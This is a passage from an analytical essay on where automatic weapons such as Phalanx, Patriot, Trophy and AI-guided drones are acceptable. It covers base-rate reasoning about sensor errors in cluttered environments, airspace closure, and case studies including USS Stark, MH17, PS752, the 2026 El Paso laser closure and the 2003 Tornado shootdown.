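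At 300 m/s, an Exocet needs a little over two minutes to cover 22.5 nautical miles, so the crew would have had time to switch the gun to automatic if they had recognized the launch. The forward lookout saw the launch but at first mistook it for something on the surface. An operator had turned off the audible missile alarm on the ship's electronic-warfare console because it went off too easily.

Sources disagree about the gun's setting. Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported that the captain, Glenn Brindel, said he kept it in manual mode and had no time to change it. The Navy's formal investigation, released with many redactions (U.S. Navy, 2018), found it still on standby. The investigation deserves more weight because it held formal hearings and compared the testimony with recorded radio traffic. It also found that the technician who operated the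 gun had left the combat center on personal business. The case for accepting the gun rests partly on the crew's ability to supervise it, but nobody was at the console at that moment.

Brindel had reasons not to leave the gun in automatic mode. Iraq was almost an ally, its aircraft flew over American warships every day, and its air force had flown 330 similar missions in nine months. Shooting one of them down would have caused a diplomatic crisis. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that Brindel was right to keep a person in charge of firing, given rules of engagement meant to prevent such incidents.

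The gun's short range weakens that argument. Stark's watch first assumed that the Mirage would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and later received an estimate of 4 nautical miles (7.4 km). Both distances are far beyond the gun's range, so an automatic Phalanx would not have fired at the aircraft unless it came much closer. Aircraft flying directly over the ship would have been at risk, but the crew could have waited to switch to automatic mode until a fighter turned toward the ship.

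Automatic mode might still not have saved Stark. The ship's only Phalanx was mounted near the stern and could turn about 150 degrees to either side. That left a 60-degree blind zone around the bow, from 330° to 030° measured clockwise from straight ahead. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missiles struck from 330°, the edge of that zone, and there is no sign that the gun detected them. The ship would have had to turn to bring the gun to bear, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* confirms that it did not. The gun was also overdue for a test firing, though nobody found evidence that it was broken. Breakdowns were common enough in the late 1990s that Phalanx guns were available only 72 to 81% of the time, according to a Navy database cited by NavWeaps.

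The Navy's investigators blamed the officers, and Brindel and Moncrief both left the Navy. The investigators' report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship before the first hit. That judgment covers all of Stark's defenses, including chaff and its own missiles, so it does not show what the gun alone could have done.

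Three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, and the crew prepared to defend the ship. They asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned toward the ship, and nobody fired.

### USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. It came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. A subsonic missile covers a mile in about five seconds, which supports RTX's description of the missile as "within seconds" of hitting a ship with more than 300 sailors. The company calls this the first engagement at sea, which must mean the first against an enemy weapon, since Jarrett's gun had fired in wartime 33 years earlier.

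By then, the Phalanx had been in service for about 44 years, and General Dynamics counts more than 850 built for 24 nations. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. Trials provide better evidence that the gun can stop missiles. In 1975, the Navy mounted a prototype on an empty destroyer and fired several types of missile at it, and the gun destroyed all of them before they reached the ship. The trials had no chaff in the air, no friendly aircraft nearby and, as far as the published accounts show, no other ship in the line of fire.

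## How clutter decides where autonomous weapons are accepted

In its 1975 trials, with nothing else in the air, the Phalanx destroyed every missile. In 1991, a Phalanx fired at a cloud of chaff and hit a friendly battleship. The difference was clutter, meaning objects and signals in the surroundings that a weapon may mistake for targets. Clutter raises the share of harmless objects among those the weapon encounters, and can also make the weapon's sensor worse at telling them from targets.

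### One sensor in two places

Suppose a sensor accepts 95% of true targets and 1% of all other objects. In a column of enemy tanks with a few farm vehicles among them, there might be nine targets for every non-target. Out of 1,000 objects, the sensor would accept 855 of the 900 targets and 1 of the 100 non-targets, so about 99.9% of the objects it accepted would be targets.

Over a town, there might be one target for every thousand non-targets. A sensor that accepts 95% of targets and 1% of non-targets would then accept an average of 0.95 targets for every 10 non-targets, so only about 9% of the objects it accepts would be targets.

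If a place holds *r* targets for each non-target, the odds that an accepted object is a target are

(0.95 / 0.01) × *r* = 95*r*

The 95 depends on the sensor and *r* on the place. For at least nine in ten accepted objects to be targets, the odds must be at least 9 to 1. This sensor reaches those odds only where there is at least one target for every ten or eleven non-targets.

Engineers could improve the sensor instead. At its existing rate of wrong acceptances, 99% of accepted objects in the town would be targets only if the sensor accepted 99,000 targets rather than 95. To reach 99% while still accepting 95% of targets, an improved sensor could wrongly accept only about one non-target in 104,000, roughly a thousandth of the existing rate. To confirm that rate by the rule of three, testers would have to show it more than 300,000 non-targets without one wrong acceptance.

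Clutter can also make the sensor worse at telling targets from other objects. If trees and buildings hide parts of vehicles, the sensor might accept only 70% of targets while accepting 5% of other objects. It would then be 14 times as likely to accept a target as another object, down from 95 times. With one target for every ten other objects, the share of accepted objects that are targets would drop from 90% to 58%, even though the mix of objects is the same.

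### Five environments

Besides an environment's ratio of targets to look-alikes, a commander needs to know how quickly the scene changes, whether radio links will work, and how well scouts can survey the area beforehand. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Environment | Civilians and look-alikes | Scene changes within | Radio conditions | Survey beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
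| Open sea | Few in mid-ocean, many near ports and straits | Hours | Good until someone jams them | Good, but ships move | Tomahawk anti-ship missile |
| Underwater | Almost no civilians | Hours | Radio barely penetrates seawater | Slow, and submarines hide | CAPTOR mine |
| Fenced border zone | Few people, but few of them attackers | Minutes | Good, and cables can replace radio | Very good | SGR-A1 sentry gun |
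| Armored combat in open country | Wrecks, friendly vehicles, some civilians | Minutes | Heavy jamming | Fair | Brimstone missile |
| Town | Very many | Seconds | Many civilian transmitters, often jamming | Poor inside buildings | Trophy vehicle protection |

The same stretch of sea can suit an autonomous weapon in one conflict and not in another. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a Chinese blockade. An invasion would fill the strait with warships and landing craft while merchant ships fled. In a blockade, China would rely on its coast guard, its maritime safety agency and its maritime militia, whose boats often look like fishing boats. The report concludes that the United States would probably not use fully autonomous weapons in a blockade, except perhaps advanced mines. Its reasons are the risk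 of escalation and the opacity of AI models, but the low ratio of targets to look-alikes supports the same conclusion. Governments can improve that ratio by ordering civilian ships and aircraft out of an area.

Underwater, nobody can easily call a weapon off, so CAPTOR's safety depended almost entirely on its restriction to submerged targets.

South Korea's SGR-A1 is a fixed gun for the demilitarized zone on the border with North Korea. According to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, it uses thermal and optical sensors to identify and track intruders, and challenges them by voice. It can fire on its own, but the guns in service reportedly need human authorization. Boulanin and colleagues likewise report that sentry guns generally pass control to a command center once they detect a target.

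This caution makes sense even in a place with fences and few civilians, because almost no one who crosses the zone on an ordinary day is attacking. In June 2024, about twenty North Korean soldiers, most of them carrying work tools, crossed the border line and turned back after South Korean broadcasts and warning shots. South Korea's military thought they had crossed by mistake. Others cross to defect. If one intruder in 200 were an attacker, only about a third of the people the invented sensor accepted as attackers would be attackers, and a real sensor would do worse because a defector and an infiltrator look much alike. In a war, attackers would outnumber everyone else crossing. There is also time to ask a person, since an intruder needs about six minutes to walk 500 meters.

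The British military adapted its air-launched Brimstone missile when the surroundings it fought in changed. The missile's radar seeker can search an area for armored vehicles by itself, which suited the tank battles it was designed for. After experience in Afghanistan, the makers added a laser seeker so that an operator could mark one vehicle when civilians or friendly troops were near. This Dual-Mode Brimstone, one of the guided munitions SIPRI surveyed in 2017, kept the radar, so crews can use either method.

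Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks from rockets and missiles. Its radars detect a projectile, its computer works out whether the projectile will hit the tank, and if so, Trophy fires a burst of metal penetrators at it. Israeli tanks have used it in and around Gaza since 2011. A rocket fired from 100 meters away at 200 m/s arrives in half a second, so a person doesn't have time to approve the shot.

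Trophy can work in a crowded street because nothing else there flies at a tank at such speed, so nearly everything it identifies as a target is one. The danger is that fragments can hit people standing beside the tank, even when the system intercepts the right object. Boulanin and colleagues write that crews can switch such protection systems off when the surroundings make them a problem. Crews have to decide this before anyone fires at them, because they get only half a second of warning.

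Radio interference can even make a radar detect objects that do not exist, as when a false missile track led a Patriot battery to shoot down a US Navy jet in 2003.

### How commanders judge clutter

The ICRC argues that users who activate an autonomous weapon must know which objects in that place could trigger it, and how the time of day and the weather affect its sensors. In practice, a commander's staff count what they see on drone video, question patrols and compare the traffic with what is usual for the hour. A short watch supports only a weak conclusion. The rule of three applies to hours of watching as it does to trials, provided that vehicles arrive independently. If the staff watch a road for two hours and see no civilian vehicle, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 an hour. To lower that limit to one vehicle in ten hours, they would have to watch for thirty hours, and by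 then their first observations would be more than a day old.

The estimate also becomes outdated when the enemy moves. Suppose the staff see nine enemy armored vehicles and one tractor, so that about 99.9% of the objects the hypothetical sensor accepts would be targets. Two hours later, eight of the armored vehicles have left and a reopened road has brought in forty cars, which lowers the figure to 70%. Either change alone would have left it above 95%, so an officer who checks only for new civilian traffic can miss much of the problem.

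According to the ICRC, instructions issued before an attack are not enough, because the attacker must do everything feasible to cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful.

The staff's knowledge of the sensor can also go out of date. In June 2026, as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted strikes on Russian logistics vehicles, Russian forces painted vivid stripes on some of them. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the striped vehicles no longer resemble the images used to train the drones' software. He expects each paint scheme to work only until developers retrain the software on thousands of new images.

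Until then, the paint also raises the share of strikes that are wrong, because the software finds fewer real targets but still mistakes other objects for targets. Switching off radars has the same effect on an anti-radar seeker.

### Target recognition in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best recent evidence on automatic target recognition in ground combat. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It reports that drones' target recognition range has grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1 km in 36 seconds, which gives an operator time to check the target if the video link still works.

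The same study finds that recognition works well in controlled settings but less well in war, because of jamming, fog, snow, darkness, dense towns and decoys such as inflatable tanks. It states in its summary that AI software counters decoys, but lists them among the obstacles that confound recognition algorithms. Both claims may be true of different decoys, but much of the evidence comes from people who make the software.

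In CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade, says that AI targeting often fails in cluttered surroundings. Trees confuse it, and it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so operators double-check its choices. This is one commander's experience, without a count of errors, but clutter would be expected to cause errors like these.

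The most impressive success rates from Ukraine don't show how often the software chooses the wrong object, because a drone can reliably hit whatever it locks on to and still lock on to the wrong thing. CSIS reports that strikes succeed 70 to 80% of the time with autonomous navigation, compared with 10 to 20% without it, because the drones keep flying to the target after jamming cuts the operator's link. Developers also claim an 80% hit rate for AI drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, a summary of reporting by David Hambling. The commander of a National Guard drone unit who had tested them reported mixed results.

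Where such a weapon is acceptable depends on the missing number. Ukrainian forces manage without it mostly by leaving the decision to strike to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that target recognition is now routine in Ukraine, but that no country has fielded a drone that does everything by itself. It names Russia's V2U as the closest, though its later pages describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, are wary of such weapons, especially because a false positive could mean friendly fire.

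The harm from a mistake also depends on distance from the front. Most civilians have left the ground closest to the fighting, so when a drone there dives on a puddle or a wreck, usually only the drone is lost. Volkov's unit mainly strikes 20 to 30 km behind the line, where its targets include trucks carrying shells on roads that civilian trucks may also use. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module that CSIS describes, recognizes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. But recognizing a minivan isn't enough to tell who is in it, and soldiers in this war often travel in civilian vehicles. The same drone therefore encounters more things that look like targets over supply roads than at the front, and hitting one by mistake is likely to do more harm.

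### Whether better sensors could make towns acceptable

The ICRC's proposed treaty would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Even this limit depends on an estimate, because a commander can establish that civilians are absent only by looking, and they may return. In a city, the harm that users have to foresee when they activate a weapon includes indirect effects, such as damage to essential services.

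Taken literally, the rule would also keep Trophy out of towns, since the ICRC counts active protection systems as autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues, in a study by the ICRC and SIPRI, are less strict. They write that planning assumptions alone are not enough among civilians, and that users would have to compensate with limits on time and area and with live supervision. They also discuss the ethical case for a person to reason about every use of force, and mention a possible exception for uninhabited military targets such as missiles and rockets. A treaty with that exception could allow Trophy.

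Others think better technology could make autonomous weapons lawful in towns. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually distinguish targets better than soldiers do, partly because they feel neither fear nor anger. Whether that would be enough depends on how one reads the law. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two readings in a SIPRI report. Under the first, the law regulates only effects, so a military may use any combination of people and machines whose effects are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires people to make certain judgments. A good enough sensor could satisfy the first reading in a town, but not the second by itself.

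Experiments could help settle the matter under the first reading. A military could put the sensor in real towns with the weapon disabled, record every object it accepts as a target, and check each one afterward, much as Aegis crews test doctrine statements at sea. The trial would need the 300,000 or more non-targets calculated above, spread over many towns. An opposing team would have to try to fool the sensor with decoys and new paint. Observers would also have to record who was near each would-be strike, since the law limits harm to bystanders even when the target is right.

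The average error rate would matter less than how much the rate varied between towns. The ICRC's argument from unpredictability would be much weaker if the rate stayed low in towns the developers had never seen. But if the rate were very low in most towns and very high in a few, the ICRC would be right to worry even if the average were lower than that of soldiers, because a commander could not tell beforehand which kind of town the weapon was entering.

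An autonomous weapon should also be compared with a person who uses the same sensor. The ICRC argues that if another weapon would let someone intervene to reduce civilian harm, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to choose it. In the town with one target per thousand non-targets, suppose a person reviews everything the invented sensor accepts, confirms 95% of the real targets and rejects 90% of the others. The share of approved strikes aimed at real targets rises from 9% to 47%. This is still far too low, but it shows that a person can improve the accuracy of any imperfect sensor. Advocates of removing that person therefore need a further argument, such as an attack that arrives too fast for human review or a radio link jammed by the enemy.

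Under the second reading, no trial could settle the question. States would have to agree on which judgments existing law reserves for people, or write a treaty that specifies them.

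## Closing airspace and separating civil traffic

A force that cannot improve a weapon's sensor can instead clear harmless objects from the area it watches. Suppose the hypothetical sensor from the town example watches an area with ten civil aircraft for every hostile one. About 10% of the aircraft it accepts as targets would be civil. If the authorities clear 90% of the civil aircraft from the area, that share falls to about 1%.

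However, closing airspace may increase the risk to aircraft that remain in it. An air defense crew that knows the airspace is closed will tend to treat anything still flying there as hostile, including an airliner whose pilots never heard about the closure. All of these measures therefore depend on who receives the notice as well as who issues it.

### From notices to weapons control orders

The mildest measure is a notice to pilots, or NOTAM, a short coded message about a hazard or restriction at a stated place, height and time. A country's civil aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, issues it. Airline dispatchers, pilots and air traffic controllers must all receive it. If the authority publishes a notice after an aircraft has taken off, the crew learns of it only if a controller or dispatcher passes it on.

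Civil aircraft may not enter a restricted zone without permission. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, each state decides who may fly over its own territory, so a rebel group or a foreign army cannot lawfully close that airspace. The FAA can impose a temporary flight restriction within hours. In a war zone, one commander, the airspace control authority, sets up restricted operations zones for all the services and publishes them in an airspace control order, usually every day. Aircrews, air-defense batteries, and artillery and drone units need the current edition.

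A missile engagement zone is a block of airspace in which ground-based missiles, not fighters, are assigned to engage air threats. The area air defense commander, who is responsible for air defense across the theater, plans the zone, and it appears in the same order. Friendly pilots need to know its boundaries because the battery crews inside do not expect friendly aircraft there.

Friendly aircraft that have to cross such a zone use a safe corridor, which the airspace control authority also publishes. It prescribes a route, height, speed and often a time window, so that a battery can recognize a friendly aircraft by how it flies even if its IFF has failed. In the Aegis example, the returning jet met every condition of the doctrine statement, but it would not have met the altitude and speed conditions if its corridor had required it to approach at 2,000 m and 200 m/s. Commanders also assign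 altitudes, such as by keeping helicopters and drones below a certain height and jets above it. An enemy who discovers a corridor can fly along it, so planners change corridors often, and each change creates a risk that a pilot or battery is using an outdated version.

The area air defense commander also issues weapons control orders, or delegates this to a subordinate. They have to reach every battery and ship, and there are three levels:

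- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything that they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at what they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

Crews may fire on an unidentified aircraft under "free" but not under "tight". An airliner does not answer military IFF as a friend, and a mobile battery may have no access to civil flight plans, so "free" is suitable only in airspace that civil traffic has left. These orders are addressed to people, but a Phalanx in automatic mode does not use IFF and engages anything that meets its firing criteria, as if the order were "free". A commander who wants "tight" has to take the gun out of automatic mode.

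### A gun beside an approach path

The US Army's land-based Phalanx, also known as Centurion, defends bases against mortar shells and rockets. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, the system can take cues from separate radars that detect incoming rounds, and an alarm warns the soldiers below.

The distances and traffic figures in this example are invented. The gun stands 2 km to the side of the approach path to a civil runway, level with a point 6 km before touchdown. On a standard 3-degree descent, airliners pass that point at a height of about 310 m, flying at 72 m/s. Shells that miss their target burst after 2.5 km.

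The gun can then reach a stretch of the approach path of

2 × √(2.5² − 2²) = 3 km

An airliner needs 42 seconds to fly through it. With 20 landings an hour, there is an airliner within reach about 23% of the time. A mortar shell may be in the air for only 25 seconds, so controllers cannot clear the path after the alarm sounds. They have to do it beforehand, and several things must be true before the crew switches to automatic:

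1. No aircraft is within reach of the shells in any direction in which the gun may fire, including behind the target.
2. No aircraft can get there before the shooting ends. In 25 seconds an airliner covers 1.8 km, so the closed area needs a radius of at least 4.3 km.
3. Everyone who flies nearby has received the closure, including medical helicopters, private pilots and the base's own drone crews, and someone has checked on radar that the last aircraft has left.
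4. The crew knows when the closure ends and takes the gun out of automatic mode before then.

Most of the fragments fall within 2.5 km of the gun, along the line of fire. Some shells will fail to burst. Four seconds of firing uses 300 shells, so if 1% fail, three live shells fly on. If they travel as far as the naval version's rounds, they can land up to 5.5 km away. The runway, 6.3 km away, is just out of range, but roads and houses may be within it. Good figures on such a weapon are hard to find. Defense Industry Daily reports that in 2020 Taiwan dropped a plan to buy the gun for airfield defense after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed.

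Closure delays flights by an amount that grows with the square of its length. If λ flights an hour are due and the runway can handle μ an hour, a closure of *c* hours causes a total delay of

½ × λ × *c*² × μ / (μ − λ)

If 20 flights are due each hour at a runway that can handle 30, a one-hour closure causes 30 flight-hours of delay, a two-hour closure causes 120, and a four-hour closure causes 480. After the two-hour closure, the queue takes another four hours to clear. In practice, airlines would cancel or divert many of these flights, which also costs money.

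The base also loses some of its own air support. If helicopters make 12 trips a day and the gun has to be on hold for five minutes each time, the base has no automatic defense for an hour a day. If the commander grounds the drones as well, the base loses its best means of finding the mortar crew.

A less disruptive arrangement is to leave the approach open and block the gun from firing toward it. The blocked sector would be about 74 degrees wide, a fifth of the circle, or about 137 degrees if it also had to protect airliners from shells that fail to burst. The enemy could work out where the gap is and fire from there. For a base attacked once a week, the gap is probably still better than closing a busy runway every day, but a base under daily fire might choose differently.

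### MH17, PS752 and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

The three airliner losses that follow show what happens when authorities leave civil traffic in an area with active air defenses. People made, or are believed to have made, the decision to fire in each case, so none is an example of a weapon choosing a target by itself.

On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where the government was fighting Russian-backed separatists, and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine had closed the airspace up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was at 33,000. That ceiling was far above the reach of shoulder-fired missiles, but a Buk can hit aircraft at more than twice that height. The Dutch Safety Board, which led the inquiry, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace entirely as a precaution. It counted 160 airliners that flew over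 the area that day before it was fully closed. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men for their part in deploying the launcher. The court could not establish who fired the missile, but thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

Ukraine had authority over the airspace but may not have known how high the threat reached. The separatists and their Russian backers, who had no such authority, knew about the launcher. In Iran, one state controlled both the missiles and the airspace.

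Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Iran's air defenses were on alert for retaliation, but its airspace was open. The operator of a Tor missile launcher fired twice at the climbing Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board. According to the final report by Iran's investigators (2021), the crew had moved the launcher and not realigned its radar with north, and the operator fired without approval from his superiors. The investigators wrote that the authorities had considered the risk to civil flights and let departures continue with military clearance for each one. They acknowledged that these precautions failed because nobody had anticipated such an identification error. A Canadian government team blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open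 and not warning airlines.

The misaligned radar also made separation by route ineffective. The airliner was on a normal departure path, but the operator's display showed it coming from a different direction. Only closing the airspace would have protected it from that error.

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defenses were firing at Ukrainian drones. An explosion outside the aircraft damaged its controls. The crew flew across the Caspian Sea to Aktau, Kazakhstan, where the aircraft crashed, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded a few meters from the aircraft. No public evidence suggests that the launcher fired without a human decision.

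Russia has a procedure, code-named "Carpet", for quickly clearing civil aircraft from an area. The head of Russia's aviation agency said it was in force around Grozny that day, while Azerbaijan's president said it began only after the aircraft had been hit. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, published in February 2025, attributed the damage to outside objects without naming a weapon, and it did not determine whether Russia should have closed the airspace earlier.

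*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the shootdowns of MH17 and PS752, USS Vincennes' shootdown of Iran Air 655, and Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft. It argues that governments wrongly treat air defenses as unproblematic because they operate in controlled conditions, and that the decisive safeguard is an operator who understands the weapon and the situation and can question the weapon's output. The cases partly support this argument, since a better-informed Tor operator might not have fired on PS752. But closing the airspace completely would have saved the passengers of MH17 and PS752 even with the same confused missile crews, so Bode and Watts may underrate control of the surroundings.

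### The El Paso closure

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered a ten-day ban on all flights below 18,000 feet around El Paso, Texas, because of US military plans to use a counter-drone laser. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, CNN, 2026) reports that El Paso's airport handles about 100 flights a day and that the FAA lifted the restriction after roughly eight hours. KVIA reported that the original notice classified the area as "National Defense Airspace" and warned pilots that they could be intercepted.

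The notice gave controllers less than three hours' warning, according to *Ce s-a întâmplat în noaptea în care spațiul aerian deasupra orașului*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a New York Times reconstruction. The ban also covered medical helicopters, so the region's main trauma center looked for other ways to move patients, and transplant organizations considered sending organs by road.

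The Trump administration blamed the closure on an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone. But sources in the government and at airlines told CNN that the Pentagon had planned to use a high-energy laser against drones without first agreeing on safety measures with the FAA, even though the two agencies were scheduled to meet about it on 20 February. Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*, that the Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use the laser that week. The object it shot down turned out to be Mylar balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

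The second account is much more likely. Its sources were anonymous, but several news organizations separately reached similar conclusions. A drone incursion also poorly explains such a rare step, since a US general told the Senate in 2024 that there were more than a thousand incursions a month along that border. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still pressing the Pentagon for an official report (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*).

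On 26 February, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone they thought was a threat. The drone belonged to CBP, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. The FAA again closed the airspace nearby. The Los Angeles Times article *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (2026) notes that the military must formally notify the FAA of any counter-drone action in US airspace. That rule protects airliners, but it would not have prevented this shootdown. The soldiers needed a shared list of government flights, like the one an airspace control order provides in a war zone.

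A laser beam that misses or passes its target continues toward whatever is behind it. On 7 and 8 March, the FAA and the military tested the Army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop, testers fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, and defense officials said it did no damage to civilian airplanes. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would not fire. At one point it shut down unexpectedly because it had picked up the signal of an airliner miles away, approaching Albuquerque.

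In this arrangement a person decides to fire and the software can only block the shot, so the software's most dangerous error is failing to notice an aircraft. By the rule of three, two days of tests are far too few to show that such an error is rare. An aircraft that transmits no signal is the obvious hard case. An officer who helped run the tests said the system also held fire for "unknown aircraft", but DefenseScoop's account does not explain how the system detects them.

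The FAA (2026) announced on 10 April that the laser poses no "undue risk to passenger aircraft" if proper controls are in place. Both agencies declined or failed to provide the text of their agreement, so outsiders cannot check which controls it requires. By September, the military credited the border laser with destroying 11 drones (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). It also planned to install lasers at the Cape Canaveral spaceport in Florida (Altman, 2026, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*).

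### US rules on counter-drone weapons near civil traffic

The military's main authority to counter drones is the U.S. Code section *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It allows the Secretary of Defense to authorize personnel to jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain facilities in the United States, such as those for missile defense or nuclear deterrence. Personnel must consider the risk of injury and, when practicable, warn the drone's operator first. The authority expires at the end of 2030.

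Before carrying out the law in any way that might affect aviation safety or the use of airspace, the Pentagon must coordinate with the Transportation Secretary and the head of the FAA. If the Transportation Secretary notifies the Pentagon of a danger to civil aviation, the Defense Secretary must consult on reducing it. The section gives the Transportation Secretary no veto over the weapon, but it preserves the FAA's power over airspace. If consultation fails, the FAA can still keep airliners away from the laser, as it did at El Paso.

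Police forces now have similar powers. A law signed on 18 December 2025 lets state and local authorities track and stop drones that pose a credible threat to certain sites and events, according to the White House's *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025). The Justice and Homeland Security departments had 180 days to publish the regulations, in coordination with the Defense and Transportation departments, according to the American Association of Airport Executives' *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*. The law adds many more users of these powers, all of whom must tell the FAA what they are doing.

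In October 2026, the government also banned unauthorized drones within one nautical mile of the Mexican border, from the ground up to 400 feet (Ryan, 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*). A drone in that strip is therefore more likely to be a legitimate target. The ban does not clear the airspace above 400 feet, where a beam aimed upward would continue, so protecting airliners there still depends on the shut-off and on coordination.

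On 9 November, the departments of Transportation, Defense, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, DefenseScoop). The FAA assesses the safety risk of each technology, recommends ways to reduce it and can restrict airspace if more protection is necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. The departments must also consider the FAA's requirements and test data when they develop new weapons.

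Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the military a different incentive four days earlier. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo in which he told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force that runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work. An officer who waits for the FAA to finish an assessment may therefore have to report the wait as a risk, even though the lack of such an assessment closed El Paso's airport.

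## Failures of the limits in Patriot and Aegis

Hegseth's memo treats a delayed shot as a risk. Patriot and Aegis crews have also mistakenly fired at friendly or civilian aircraft, and official investigators have examined the best-known cases in detail.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. Crews can also set each launcher to "ready" or to "standby", which prevents it from firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the system's 2003 accidents for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

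### The British Tornado

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Americans had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

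Patriot's computer classifies a track by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might own. Anti-radiation missiles dive at the radar they are attacking. The Patriot fired from inside the air base, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*, so a jet coming in to land was also descending toward the radar.

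Other limits should have protected the Tornado. Its IFF should have identified it but had failed without anyone noticing. Headquarters might have recognized it as a returning jet, but FlightGlobal reports that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The battery was therefore operating "autonomously", which here means without a link to headquarters, not that its missiles launched themselves. The British board of inquiry also listed aircraft routing and airspace control among the contributing factors.

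Only the IFF failure was specific to that flight. The broad criteria and missing equipment affected every aircraft that approached the battery, so one more fault was enough to cause the accident. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so an IFF failure rate of one in a thousand would have left about 41 sorties without this protection.

According to The Cove, three minutes passed between classification and destruction. The newly trained operators accepted the computer's label of the jet as an anti-radiation missile and fired. A British minister told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defense rules of engagement (Hansard, 2004). US investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and was not negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The rules therefore allowed a crew to shoot down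 a friendly jet based on a wrong label and the lack of an IFF response. Iraq probably launched no anti-radiation missiles during the invasion, because aircraft normally launch them and its air force never flew, but the crew could not have known that on the third night of the war.

Hawley blames the Army's habit of relying on automatic mode for both of Patriot's fratricides in 2003. But the official accounts describe the shot at the Tornado as the crew's decision. If those accounts are right, requiring a person's approval would not have prevented the shot, because the crew approved it.

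### The US Navy F/A-18

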